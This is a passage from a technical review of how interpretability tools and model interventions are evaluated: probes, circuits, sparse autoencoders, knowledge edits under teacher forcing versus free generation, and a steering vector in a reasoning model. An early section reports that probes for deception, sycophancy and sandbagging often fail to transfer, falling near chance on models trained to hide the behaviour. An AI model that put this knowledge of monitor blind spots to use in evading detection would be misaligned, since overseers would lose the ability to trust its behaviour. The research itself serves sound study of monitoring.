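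AxBench shows that a detector can score well from wording alone. One of its tasks is to detect whether a passage contains a concept, scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). A linear probe reached 0.940, but a classifier that only counted words and used no activations reached 0.914. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a detector could also gain by telling the two models' text apart. The test set included some harder negatives by GPT-4o mini, which limits this advantage.

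How well a direction detected concepts was also a poor predictor of how well it steered generation. Wu and colleagues found that the linear probe's direction and the difference-of-averages vector were equally good at detecting concepts, but when used for steering, the probe's direction scored an average of 0.10 out of 2, less than half the other vector's score.

*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compares probes trained on off-policy responses with probes trained on three kinds of on-policy response, in which the model shows the behaviour naturally, because it has an incentive to, or because the prompt asks for it. Probes for behaviours visible in the text transferred well between settings. Probes for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which depend on the model's intention, were the most likely to fail. When natural examples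 are unavailable, the paper recommends testing a probe on incentivised on-policy responses to predict whether it will work in real monitoring.

Related experiments suggest why these failures happen and how large they can be. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removed passages that revealed a behaviour, such as a system prompt or written reasoning, and AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points across settings. On models the study trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it, probes for sandbagging reached 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text, and probes for bias reached 0.58, compared with 0.74. In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, probes on five small models averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from their own training dataset but 0.468 on other deception datasets. Both experiments show that a high score on one body of text may not carry over to another, but neither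 isolates the effect of off-policy text, because the first changes the evidence in the text and the second changes the whole dataset.

Full rollouts would also test a probe at realistic lengths. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever any token's score passes a threshold, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token gives a 12% chance of a false alarm in 128 tokens and a 64% chance in 1,024, if false alarms are independent across tokens. A test on short passages would greatly understate how often this monitor raises false alarms in long rollouts.

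### Activation patching and circuits

Activation patching, like the causal tracing that guides some knowledge edits, usually measures an effect at a single position. In a standard task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Researchers copy in an activation from another sentence and measure how this changes the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

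A circuit is a small set of model components, such as attention heads, that can perform a task while the rest of the model is disabled. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the average score on the task, often the logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with all attention heads disabled. A faithfulness of 0.9 means that the circuit alone accounts for 90% of the full model's advantage over the disabled one. It does not mean that the circuit would choose the same token in 90% of cases, or write the same sentence. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses KL divergence and task accuracy instead, which come closer to comparing what the circuit and the model would output.

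Scoring more of the answer can change the result even when the model generates no text. In its main experiments, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found and scored circuits on the first token of the answer. In one task the right answer was an expression such as "2 * 5", so the score depended only on the "2". The paper also rescored the circuits in Qwen3-8B on whole answers, which were supplied rather than generated by the circuits. Faithfulness scores on this task then fell for most circuits found on language tasks, while scores on two other tasks stayed broadly similar.

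Circuits can also be sensitive to context, which changes with every token in a rollout. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 circuits on reworded versions of the "Mary and John" task. One circuit had a faithfulness of 0.07 on the two-person sentences it was derived from and −0.62 on sentences with three people. This is weak evidence about transfer, because a circuit with a score of 0.07 had hardly captured the original task.

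Shih and colleagues ran a rare test of the same activation edit on both fixed and generated text. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves through eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At one written state, they flipped this bit in the residual stream but left the written token unchanged. If the model computes from the internal value, the next hidden bit should follow from the flipped one. They tested this under two sets of rules, each based on a different mathematical group of order eight, first on supplied correct text and then on text the model had generated.

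| Measure | Quaternion rules, supplied text | Quaternion rules, own text | Dihedral rules, supplied text | Dihedral rules, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows the edit | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Advantage of the actual next move over another move | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Final answer follows the edit | – | 0.72 | – | 0.85 |

Random edits of the same kind succeeded in about 2% of cases on supplied text, so the effect is real both there and on the model's own text. Under the quaternion rules, the effect was weaker on the model's own text and fell below the 0.70 threshold that Shih and colleagues had set in advance. They scored only rollouts in which the model had made no mistake before the edit (46% under the quaternion rules and 77% under the dihedral rules), so the results don't cover edits made after a mistake.

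This filter also makes the drop from 0.80 to 0.66 harder to interpret. The generated text was identical to the correct text up to the edit, so the activations must have matched those under teacher forcing. The difference probably comes from which cases passed the filter, or from the visible part of the next state, which the model writes before the next hidden bit. The rollout's real addition is the measured effect on the final answer, since the generated tokens can carry the edit into later moves.

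In another of their experiments, copying the activation from a correct prompt at one layer gave less than 2% of the gain from copying it at that layer and all later ones. Steering vectors at the same layer gave 54% of that gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference in activation between the two prompts. A vector can therefore have a large effect at one position, producing the right next token, without recreating the state in which the model would normally produce it. The experiment did not test whether the text that follows would also be normal.

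*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) disables a circuit on several datasets where the answer appears in a supplied passage, and takes a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the circuit matters. This shows that the model needs the circuit for the task, but not that the circuit could write the answer alone. Testing that would require generating the full answer with only the circuit active. There seems to be no published test of this kind for a language-model circuit, though one may exist.

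### Sparse autoencoders and replacement models

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few active features, always with some error. To judge how much the error matters, researchers put the rebuilt activation back into the model and measure the increase in next-token loss on existing text, or the KL divergence from the original predictions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a transcoder instead takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder produces a replacement model whose internal steps are easier to trace.

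Reconstructing a model's activations accurately is a different goal from matching its predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built replacement models from a small share of the original neurons plus a trained linear correction. These models matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Some of what a transcoder captures is therefore irrelevant to the next token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that autoencoders trained to match the model's predictions instead of its activations can route the computation differently from the original model, so good next-token agreement does not guarantee that a replacement works in the same way.

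A small average KL divergence per token does not guarantee similar rollouts. Suppose a replacement model's predictions diverge from the original model's by an average of 0.1 nats per token on responses the original model generated. By the chain rule, the total over 100 tokens is 10 nats, far too large for Pinsker's inequality to rule out a complete change in behaviour. Researchers who already measure KL divergence on dataset text could get a more useful number by measuring it on the original model's responses and reporting the total per response.

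Attribution graphs are tied even more closely to one text. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues (2025), a graph shows which features contributed to a particular next token. To keep the contributions simple to calculate, the method freezes the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt and adds correction terms for the transcoders' errors. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence about other text. The frozen patterns do not cover later tokens, so a researcher explaining a whole answer has to build a new graph for each token of interest. The graph also does not show why the model attended to one position rather than another.

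*DifFRACT* (2026) comes closest to a rollout of a complete replacement model, but it tested image diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in several steps. It replaced all the models' MLPs with transcoders at every step and compared the results with the original models' on 512 prompts. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so errors can accumulate as they do in text, but the number of steps is small and fixed, and the model doesn't choose between tokens. No equivalent test for a language model appears to have been published. Such a test would be simple to design. The replacement model would answer the prompts of a suite such as AxBench from the first token, and researchers would compare its answers with the original model's at several lengths.

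## Knowledge edits tested with the correct answer supplied

A knowledge edit is easier to check than most interventions because the edited model should give one short, known answer. The usual check is fixed-text scoring, which measures the share of the correct answer's tokens that the model ranks first. Several studies have compared this score with the answers the model writes itself, and one changed only the decoding.

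### How ROME writes a fact into a model

ROME, a 2022 editing method, is based on causal tracing. According to Liu and colleagues, the most important token for a fact is often the last one in the subject's name, and the most important layer is often an MLP. ROME changes one weight matrix $W$ in such an MLP.

The matrix works like a lookup table. The subject's name produces a vector $k$, which $W$ turns into an output that helps determine the answer. The editor picks an output $m$ that would lead to the new answer and looks for a change $\Delta$ that makes $k$ produce it. For a single fact, many methods of this family minimise

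$$\|(W+\Delta)k - m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

The first term writes the new fact. The second discourages changes to the output for other inputs $k_j$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The solution is

$$\Delta = (m - Wk)\,k^\top \Big(kk^\top + \lambda \sum_j k_j k_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

This is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, like ROME's own update. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

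The formula has no term for text that the edited model will write. Editing methods also generally use teacher forcing to learn the new answer. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the resulting mismatch with free generation a key reason that edits fail in use.

### What teacher forcing can hide

One question in the QAEdit benchmark, described below, is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola". Suppose each word is one token and the edited model would answer "Pablo Casals". Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first word wrong. The test then supplies "Horacio", after which "Coppola" is the most probable word, so the model scores 0.5. In free generation, the model continues from "Pablo" instead and never reaches a position where "Coppola" is likely.

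With greedy decoding and the same prompt, teacher forcing can't turn a wrong answer into a fully correct one. If every token of the answer ranks first after the correct prefix, the model will also write exactly that answer by itself. Teacher forcing therefore only gives extra partial credit to answers that contain a mistake. A wrong answer of at most $L$ tokens loses at least $1/L$ of its score, so if the average score is $a$,

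$$\text{share of answers with a mistake} \le L\,(1-a)$$

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that most editing datasets have answers of fewer than five tokens. At that length, a teacher-forced score of 0.985 means that at most 6% of answers contain a mistake, but a score of 0.838 allows up to 65%. High scores are therefore quite informative about the answer's own tokens, while middling ones are not.

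Partial credit also means that an unedited model can score above zero. In tests by Jung and colleagues, an unedited Llama 3.1 8B model scored 0.331 on the new answers in ZsRE, a common editing dataset. After a run of edits with the GRACE method, the model scored 0.378 under teacher forcing but gave the new answer in only 2.1% of cases when it generated freely. Most of the 0.378 was probably credit that the unedited model would also have received.

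### The QAEdit comparison

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the usual test with ordinary question answering. They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing datasets and used only those that a model had answered wrongly before editing. They applied each edit separately to the original model.

The study tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, though MEND did not work with Llama-3-8b. ROME and MEMIT locate and change weights, FT-M fine-tunes weights on the new answer, and MEND uses a second network to compute the weight change. GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and store edits in an added memory.

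On Llama-2-7b-chat, the six methods averaged about 97% reliability (success on the edited question itself) under the customary test and 38.5% in realistic question answering. Across all three models, the averages on QAEdit were 95.6% and 38.9%. The averages also fell on two older editing datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions do not explain the gap. The customary test also made very different methods look alike. On Llama-2-7b-chat, FT-M's score fell from 1.000 under the customary test to 0.611 in the realistic one, while GRACE's fell from 0.983 to 0.012.

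The two tests differ in four ways:

| | Customary test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the bare question used for the edit | a short instruction, then the question |
| Decoding | teacher forcing | free generation |
| End of the answer | cut at the correct answer's length | the model stops by itself |
| Score | share of matching tokens | a judge model marks the answer right or wrong |

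The headline gap therefore combines the effects of all four changes.

### One change at a time

Yang and colleagues tested five methods on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions to separate these effects. Within each block of the table, each row changes one thing from the row above. In the last row of each block, "stops by itself" means the answer ends at a full stop, a line break or the model's end-of-text token.

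| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare question** | | | | | |
| Teacher forcing, token match | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Free generation, token match | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
| Free generation, judge | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Model stops by itself, judge | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.046 |
| **With instructions** | | | | | |
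| Teacher forcing, token match | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Free generation, token match | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Free generation, judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Model stops by itself, judge | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

The second row of each block shows the effect of decoding alone. With a bare question, switching to free generation lowered ROME's score only from 0.985 to 0.967. With instructions, ROME's score fell from 0.930 to 0.851 and WISE's from 0.838 to 0.592. The instructions were only the line "Please answer the question:" and the labels "Q:" and "A:", but they made the edited answer less certain. More answers then contained a mistake, so teacher forcing added more partial credit.

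Teacher forcing explains only part of the headline gap. For ROME with a bare question, switching from teacher forcing to free decoding accounts for 4% of the fall from the first row to the fourth, and letting the model stop by itself accounts for 94%. From the bare customary test to the full realistic one, decoding accounts for 18% of ROME's fall and stopping for 53%. Averaged over the five methods, each accounts for just under a third of the fall in that second comparison. These shares depend partly on the order of the changes, and some orders are impossible because a model can't end its own answer while the test supplies its tokens.

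### Answers that run on

Cutting the output at the correct answer's length hides what the model would have written next. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, another wrote the expected "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Failing to stop after the correct answer is a failure in free generation, but it need not involve compounding errors. When the answer should end, the prefix is the question and the correct answer, just as it would be under teacher forcing. A fixed-text test could therefore catch the failure by scoring one more position, which the usual test omits, and checking whether a stop token ranks first. Finding out what the model adds still requires generating text, since it may add a harmless detail, repeat itself or contradict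 the answer.

Li and colleagues trained edited models further with reinforcement learning on the models' own answers. Without a reward for consistency, the models often stated the new fact and then immediately went back to the old one. A test that cuts off the output after the new fact would mark these answers as correct.

The edit may not cause all of the overrun. A bare question gives a model little indication that it should answer briefly, and with instructions, ROME's loss from running on fell from 0.476 to 0.227. The answer is wrong for the model's user whatever causes the overrun, but reporting separately whether it begins correctly and whether it ends correctly would help show whether the edit worked.

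Some newer tests, such as *HoReN* (2026), let the edited model generate its own answer but still fix the number of tokens to the length of the correct one. The scores therefore include errors that spread within the answer but exclude anything the model would generate after that point.

### Side effects measured under teacher forcing

Edits should also leave unrelated answers unchanged, a property called locality. Liu and colleagues tested whether the usual teacher-forced score detects changes to these answers. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 ZsRE edits in Llama 3 8B and varied $\lambda$, the weight on preserving the model's behavior on other inputs. They compared the teacher-forced score on unrelated questions with the share of those questions for which the edits did not change the model's most probable first answer token.

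| Weight $\lambda$ | Teacher-forced token accuracy | Same first token as before |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 150 | 42.9% | 29.4% |

The usual score was slightly higher after the edits, even though the first token changed on more than half of the questions at the usual setting. Ranking methods by this score can also be misleading. Among ten editing methods, AdaEdit had the highest teacher-forced locality on ZsRE, at 48.0%, but kept the same first token on only 13.8% of questions.

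The first-token measure may exaggerate the damage. If the model learns from 2,000 short answers to begin with a name instead of "The", its first token changes even when the fact it states doesn't. The share of unrelated answers that matched the dataset word for word rose from 0.2% to as much as 10% after editing, which is some evidence of this. Liu and colleagues prefer first-token measures because supplied answer tokens can't influence them, but acknowledge that they don't capture the rest of a generated answer.

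### Whether the gap has narrowed

The 2026 results range from almost no gap to a very large one. The table compares reliability after long series of edits in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The CounterFact rows come from *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026), and the others from Jung and colleagues, who introduced the GLIME method.

| Method | Dataset and model | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
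|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | CounterFact, Llama 3 | 80.3% | 66.6% |
| LocFT-BF | CounterFact, Llama 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| KLOD | CounterFact, Llama 3 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| AlphaEdit | ZsRE, Llama 3.1 | 88.2% | 53.8% |
| GLIME | ZsRE, Llama 3.1 | 91.5% | 67.0% |
| GLIME | MQuAKE, Llama 3.1 | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| AlphaEdit | MQuAKE, Qwen2.5 | 98.6% | 20.1% |

The two studies define success in free generation differently. Jeong and colleagues cut the output at the first full stop or line break and required an exact match, so a correct answer failed if more words followed it in the same sentence. Jung and colleagues allowed 16 tokens and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right words anywhere. They also put the question in a chat format they had not used for the edits.

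Decoding alone cannot explain the fall from 98.6% to 20.1%. If the prompt stayed the same, the bound above means that at most 5.6% of answers with up to four tokens could contain a mistake at a teacher-forced score of 98.6%. Most of the fall must come from the new prompt format or the 16-token limit. In one Llama 3.1 example, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied that it had no information about the person. The rule that accepts the right words anywhere can also raise scores. On reworded MQuAKE questions, GLIME's score in Qwen2.5 rose from 0.716 under teacher forcing to 0.812 in free generation.

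The two fine-tuning methods, LocFT-BF and KLOD, closed the gap on CounterFact. LocFT-BF was introduced in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), written by much of the group behind QAEdit. Earlier studies had trained on each new fact until the model learned it and then moved on, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Training on the whole set of facts repeatedly raised FT-M's reliability on 1,000 ZsRE edits from 75.3% to 99.7%. LocFT-BF adds training in small batches and a better choice of layer. KLOD stops training on an answer once its tokens are probable enough, and penalises changes to the probabilities of other tokens.

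CounterFact, however, leaves little room for partial credit. Under teacher forcing, the unedited Llama 3 model scored only 0.9% on it, compared with 26.0% on ZsRE. The near-perfect results therefore mainly show that these models stop after a short correct answer to the prompt used for the edit. On reworded prompts, both methods succeeded in only about half of the cases, with or without teacher forcing. LocFT-BF also changed most unrelated predictions, with a locality score of 1.9% under teacher forcing, compared with 44.8% for KLOD. Jeong and colleagues did not measure locality in free generation.

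Older methods still do badly when the test is realistic and the edits accumulate. Li and colleagues made 1,000 ZsRE edits in Llama 3 8B, let the model stop on its own, and had a judge grade the answers. Reliability was 16.6% for FT-M and 18.7% for AlphaEdit. Extra reinforcement learning raised these figures to 62.9% and 50.4%, but the unedited model's score only rose from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the edits had stored something that the models rarely expressed in their answers. The gain doesn't prove that unfamiliar prefixes caused the low scores, since the training also rewarded a clean format and concise answers.

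Methods for testing knowledge edits have improved more clearly than the typical edit has. In *CrispEdit*, for example, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) test edits in free generation because teacher forcing supplies both the correct prefix and the answer's length. However, *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* describes teacher forcing as still widely used.

The remaining gap may be largest for edits that teach a whole passage. In a long text, earlier sentences can make a new fact a plausible continuation even if the model has not learned it. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the training loss can then understate how much the model still has to learn. Without the passage in their context, edited models struggle to recall the new facts, especially those from late in the text.

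## A steering vector that rescues fixed prefixes and harms full generation

Knowledge edits usually show their effect within a few words of output. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so an intervention can affect much more text. Lu and colleagues used one steering vector on such a model in all three regimes. The vector more than doubled the model's success rate when the model continued from failed or overlong reasoning, but cut its accuracy by more than half when applied from the first response token. On fixed text, the steered model's predictions were good enough to train a copy that outperformed the original.

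### Building the vector

The main experiments use DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. It attempted 512 mathematics problems four times each, producing 2,048 reasoning traces. A trace went into the positive group if it reached the correct final answer and had at most 8,192 tokens. All other traces formed the contrast group.

The positive group had 914 traces. The contrast group had 913 traces that were correct but too long and 221 that were incorrect, so about 80% of it was correct. The vector therefore mainly separates short successes from long ones, and to a lesser extent from failures.

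Lu and colleagues took the activations at the first 8,192 tokens of each trace, or at all its tokens if it was shorter. They scaled each activation to length 1 and averaged within each group to get $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The vector $d$ is the difference between the averages, also scaled to length 1, and steering adds it in proportion to the size of the current activation:

$$d = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|}, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha\,\|h_t\|\,d$$

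At the chosen strength of 0.30, the added vector is 30% as long as the activation it changes.

Cutting traces at 8,192 tokens removes the conclusion and final answer from long correct traces but not from short ones. The vector may therefore point partly towards the state of a model about to finish.

### One vector in three regimes

To test continuation from a fixed prefix, Lu and colleagues took one contrast-group trace for each of 256 other problems. They kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the trace and let the model write two continuations of up to 12,288 tokens. The recovery rate, the share of continuations that reached a verified correct answer, rose from 26.6% without steering (about 136 of 512) to 66.0% with it (about 338 of 512).

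In full rollouts, they applied the same vector at the same layer and strength each time the model predicted a response token. The model answered each of 120 problems from four competition mathematics sets 12 times. Its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 25.6%.

In the fixed-text use, an unsteered copy of the model (the student) generated answers to training problems. Under teacher forcing, a frozen, steered copy (the teacher) predicted each token of these answers from the text before it, and training moved the student's predictions towards the teacher's. This is called on-policy distillation because the student writes the text it is trained on. The trained student scored 71.9% on the competition problems without steering.

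The 71.9% is a different model's score on full rollouts, so it is only indirect evidence about the steered model's predictions on fixed text. It may also be slightly too high, because Lu and colleagues chose which stage of training to report by following the protocol in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026). That paper reported both the best result during training and the result after 100 steps, which averaged 64.8% and 63.4% for Qwen3-8B. Choosing the best stage could therefore account for part of the student's 4.3-point gain, but probably not all of it. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector with a random one, a shuffled one or its own reverse, accuracy declined as training continued.

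They repeated the full-rollout test and the training on four more models:

| Model | Steering strength | Unsteered | Steered in full rollout | Trained student, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.30 | 40.4% | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.10 | 64.1% | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 63.3% | 62.1% | 68.0% |
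| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 65.3% |

The student improved in all five cases, while steering the original model directly never improved it by more than 0.1 points. Lu and colleagues give recovery rates only for the first model, so the evidence that steering rescues fixed prefixes but harms full generation comes from that model alone.

### How the steered model can improve a student

If training had made the student's predictions equal the teacher's after every prefix the student might write, the two models would generate the same texts with the same probabilities, and the student would also score about 25.6%. Training must therefore have helped by moving the student's predictions only part of the way toward the teacher's.

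Several settings kept it from going further. Training lasted only 200 updates and used only the first 4,096 tokens of each response. The loss also limits how much any single token can contribute. If $p^T(v)$ and $p^S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$, the loss at one position is

$$\sum_{v} \min\left(p^T(v)\,\log\frac{p^T(v)}{p^S(v)},\; 0.06\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues introduced this cap because the teacher's and student's probabilities differed far more on stylistic words than on mathematical tokens, so the stylistic words dominated training. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.3, the token's contribution is 0.26. This is above the cap, so training no longer pushes the student to raise that token's probability. Training therefore leaves out many of the largest probability increases that steering causes,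 while a full rollout includes all of them.

A bad prediction by the teacher also does limited damage, because it never enters the text. This may be why the result depends so little on steering strength. With strengths of 0.05 and 0.75 at the same layer, the students reached between 68.7% and 69.9%, above the original model's 67.6%. If a strength of 0.30 ruins most full rollouts, 0.75 probably does too, but the teacher's predictions at 0.75 were still useful.

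In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same contrast. They chose steering strengths by letting the teacher generate freely and keeping its response length close to normal. The added vectors were about 9% to 19% as large as the activations. Steering Qwen3-4B directly with these vectors left its average accuracy on three competition sets nearly unchanged, but training a student with the steered teacher raised the student's accuracy from 59.4% to 61.1%. The teacher also had a reference solution in its prompt, and the same training without steering lowered accuracy to 52.5%, so the vectors mainly offset the harm from training with this teacher. The experiment supports the claim that a vector can be more useful in a teacher than in the model that answers, but it shows no collapse like the one from 67.6% to 25.6%.

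### The recovery test is also free generation

It would be easy to read the main result as a clean comparison between supplied and self-generated text. But in the recovery test the model also writes freely, for up to 12,288 tokens. This is about a hundred times the 128-token limit of AxBench. If feedback from steered text were enough to ruin an answer, much of the damage should have appeared there too. The two tests also differ in more than their starting point:

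| | Continuation from a fixed prefix | Full rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 256 set aside for choosing the layer and strength | 120 from competitions |
| Supplied response text | part of a failed or overlong trace | none |
| Limit on new tokens | 12,288 | 38,912 |
| Temperature | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sampling restricted to the 20 most probable tokens | yes | no |
| Layer and strength chosen by this test | yes | no |

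The last row suggests that selection may have inflated the recovery rate. Lu and colleagues tried 78 combinations of 6 layers and 13 strengths and chose the one with the highest recovery rate. The highest of 78 noisy scores is usually an overestimate. With 512 continuations of 256 prefixes, the standard error of one recovery rate is about 2 to 3 percentage points. If all 78 settings were equally good, the best would exceed their average by about 5 to 7 points by chance. The observed increase was 39 points, so selection could explain only part of it.

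The choice of traces matters more. The recovery test starts only from failed or overlong traces, so it can't measure harm to short correct ones, which an intervention can harm most. In full rollout, accuracy fell by 42 points from 67.6%. Steering must therefore have spoiled at least 62% of the answers that would have been correct, and more if it rescued any that would have failed.

Other experiments also show that an intervention that helps failing traces may not help when applied to all traces. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems and inserted "Wait, let me double check." just before the final answer. Inserting it for every problem lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, while inserting it only for the 12% of answers that a classifier predicted would be wrong lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Steering vectors used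 in place of the sentence raised accuracy by less than one point either way. The experiment shows that an intervention can spoil many correct answers, but not that steering generally does so.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, compared the direction in which unsteered teachers push a student with the direction that would most improve the student's chance of success. The two agreed better on incorrect responses than on correct ones, but only weakly on both. For one small model, agreement averaged 0.044 and 0.011 respectively, on a scale from −1 to 1. Continuing another model's reasoning also seems to be partly a separate skill. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, found that training a model to solve problems from the start gave it only limited gains in continuing a weaker model's reasoning. A higher recovery rate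 is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at solving whole problems.

### Whether the vector mainly shortens answers

The gain and the loss might both occur because steering makes the model reach its answer sooner. That would help in a test with a tight token limit and hurt on problems that need long reasoning.

Suppose a correct trace has 20,000 tokens and the test keeps the first quarter. Finishing it the same way would take another 15,000 tokens, more than the limit of 12,288, so the unsteered model could count as failing even though its reasoning was sound. This may have happened often, since most traces in the original contrast group were correct but long. A vector that shortens reasoning would raise the recovery rate without improving the reasoning.

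The limit for competition problems is 38,912 tokens, so stopping early has less benefit there and may reduce accuracy. Length and accuracy changed together when *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at different strengths. Accuracy on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 75.2% with an average of 3,042 tokens to 84.9% with 3,703.

The training experiments also suggest that length is an important part of what the vector represents. A vector built only from short and long correct traces improved the student throughout the first 100 updates. One built from correct and incorrect traces of matched length helped at first, but the student's accuracy then fell below that of the original model. The words the steered teacher promoted are less clear evidence. In final answers, its training signal promoted "Therefore" and "Thus" and suppressed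 "But". Where the model was uncertain, the signal suppressed "perhaps" but promoted "wait", which often introduces more reasoning.

Lu and colleagues do not report how long the steered full rollouts were. If they were short, the model probably answered too soon, but if many reached the token limit, it more likely repeated itself or failed to conclude.

Longer generation could also cause a loss of this size, even with no preference for short answers. In the recovery test, 34% of steered continuations failed within 12,288 tokens. If the same share of the remaining responses failed in every further 12,288 tokens, about 27% would survive to 38,912 tokens, close to the measured 25.6%. But this estimate assumes that every response runs to its limit and that steering causes every failure. Those assumptions are unlikely to hold, so the close match is probably a coincidence.

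### Strength and model change together

The five-model table can't separate the effect of steering strength on the collapse from that of the model, because no model has a full-rollout score at two strengths. The two large losses occurred at 0.30 and the small changes at 0.05 to 0.10, but both models steered at 0.30 came from DeepSeek's reasoning training and the other three did not. Architecture is an unlikely explanation, because DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B shares its architecture with Qwen3-8B, which lost only 1.2 points.

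Steering strength alone can have this effect within one model. Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to make its reasoning longer or shorter. Accuracy changed by only about one point at strengths up to 0.4, but from about 0.8 the model repeated steps in a loop. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) also reports that too large a steering vector severely damages the language of DeepSeek-style reasoning models. These studies scale their vectors differently, so their thresholds don't show whether 0.30 was too strong for Lu and colleagues' model.

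Excessive strength cannot be the whole explanation either. At the same layer and strength, the same model reached correct answers in 66% of its continuations, which would not have happened if that strength reliably made text incoherent. If strength is the problem, its effect must depend on something else that differs between the tests, such as the supplied prefix, the difficulty of the problems or the length of the response.

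Steering every generated token isn't inherently harmful either. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors learned by reinforcement learning raised a model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 21.5% to 25.8%, close to the 26.4% from training all its weights. Reinforcement learning scores the text a model generates with the vector in place, so a vector that ruined full rollouts would have received a low reward. Lu and colleagues fixed their vector's strength without first testing it this way.

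### Runs that would isolate the cause

This case shows that the same steering vector, applied at the same layer and strength, can greatly improve a model's continuations from a fixed prefix while making its full generations much worse. It also shows that a steered model can be a useful teacher when most of its own answers are wrong. It does not show that the model's self-generated text caused the decline.

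The most direct test would repeat the recovery experiment with no prefix. The model would answer the same 256 problems from the first response token, at temperature 1.1, with and without steering. Problems that are easy for the model would now count too. A full answer takes more tokens than the end of one, so both versions should have the 38,912-token limit. If steering still helped, the harm in the original comparison would probably come from the competition problems or the lower temperature. If steering did harm, the supplied text would be the most likely reason for the different results.

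A second experiment would vary the steering strength during full generation. Running the first DeepSeek model at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and Qwen3-8B at 0.30, would separate the effect of strength from the effect of the model. Steering with a random vector at 0.30 would show how much of the loss any disturbance of that size would cause.

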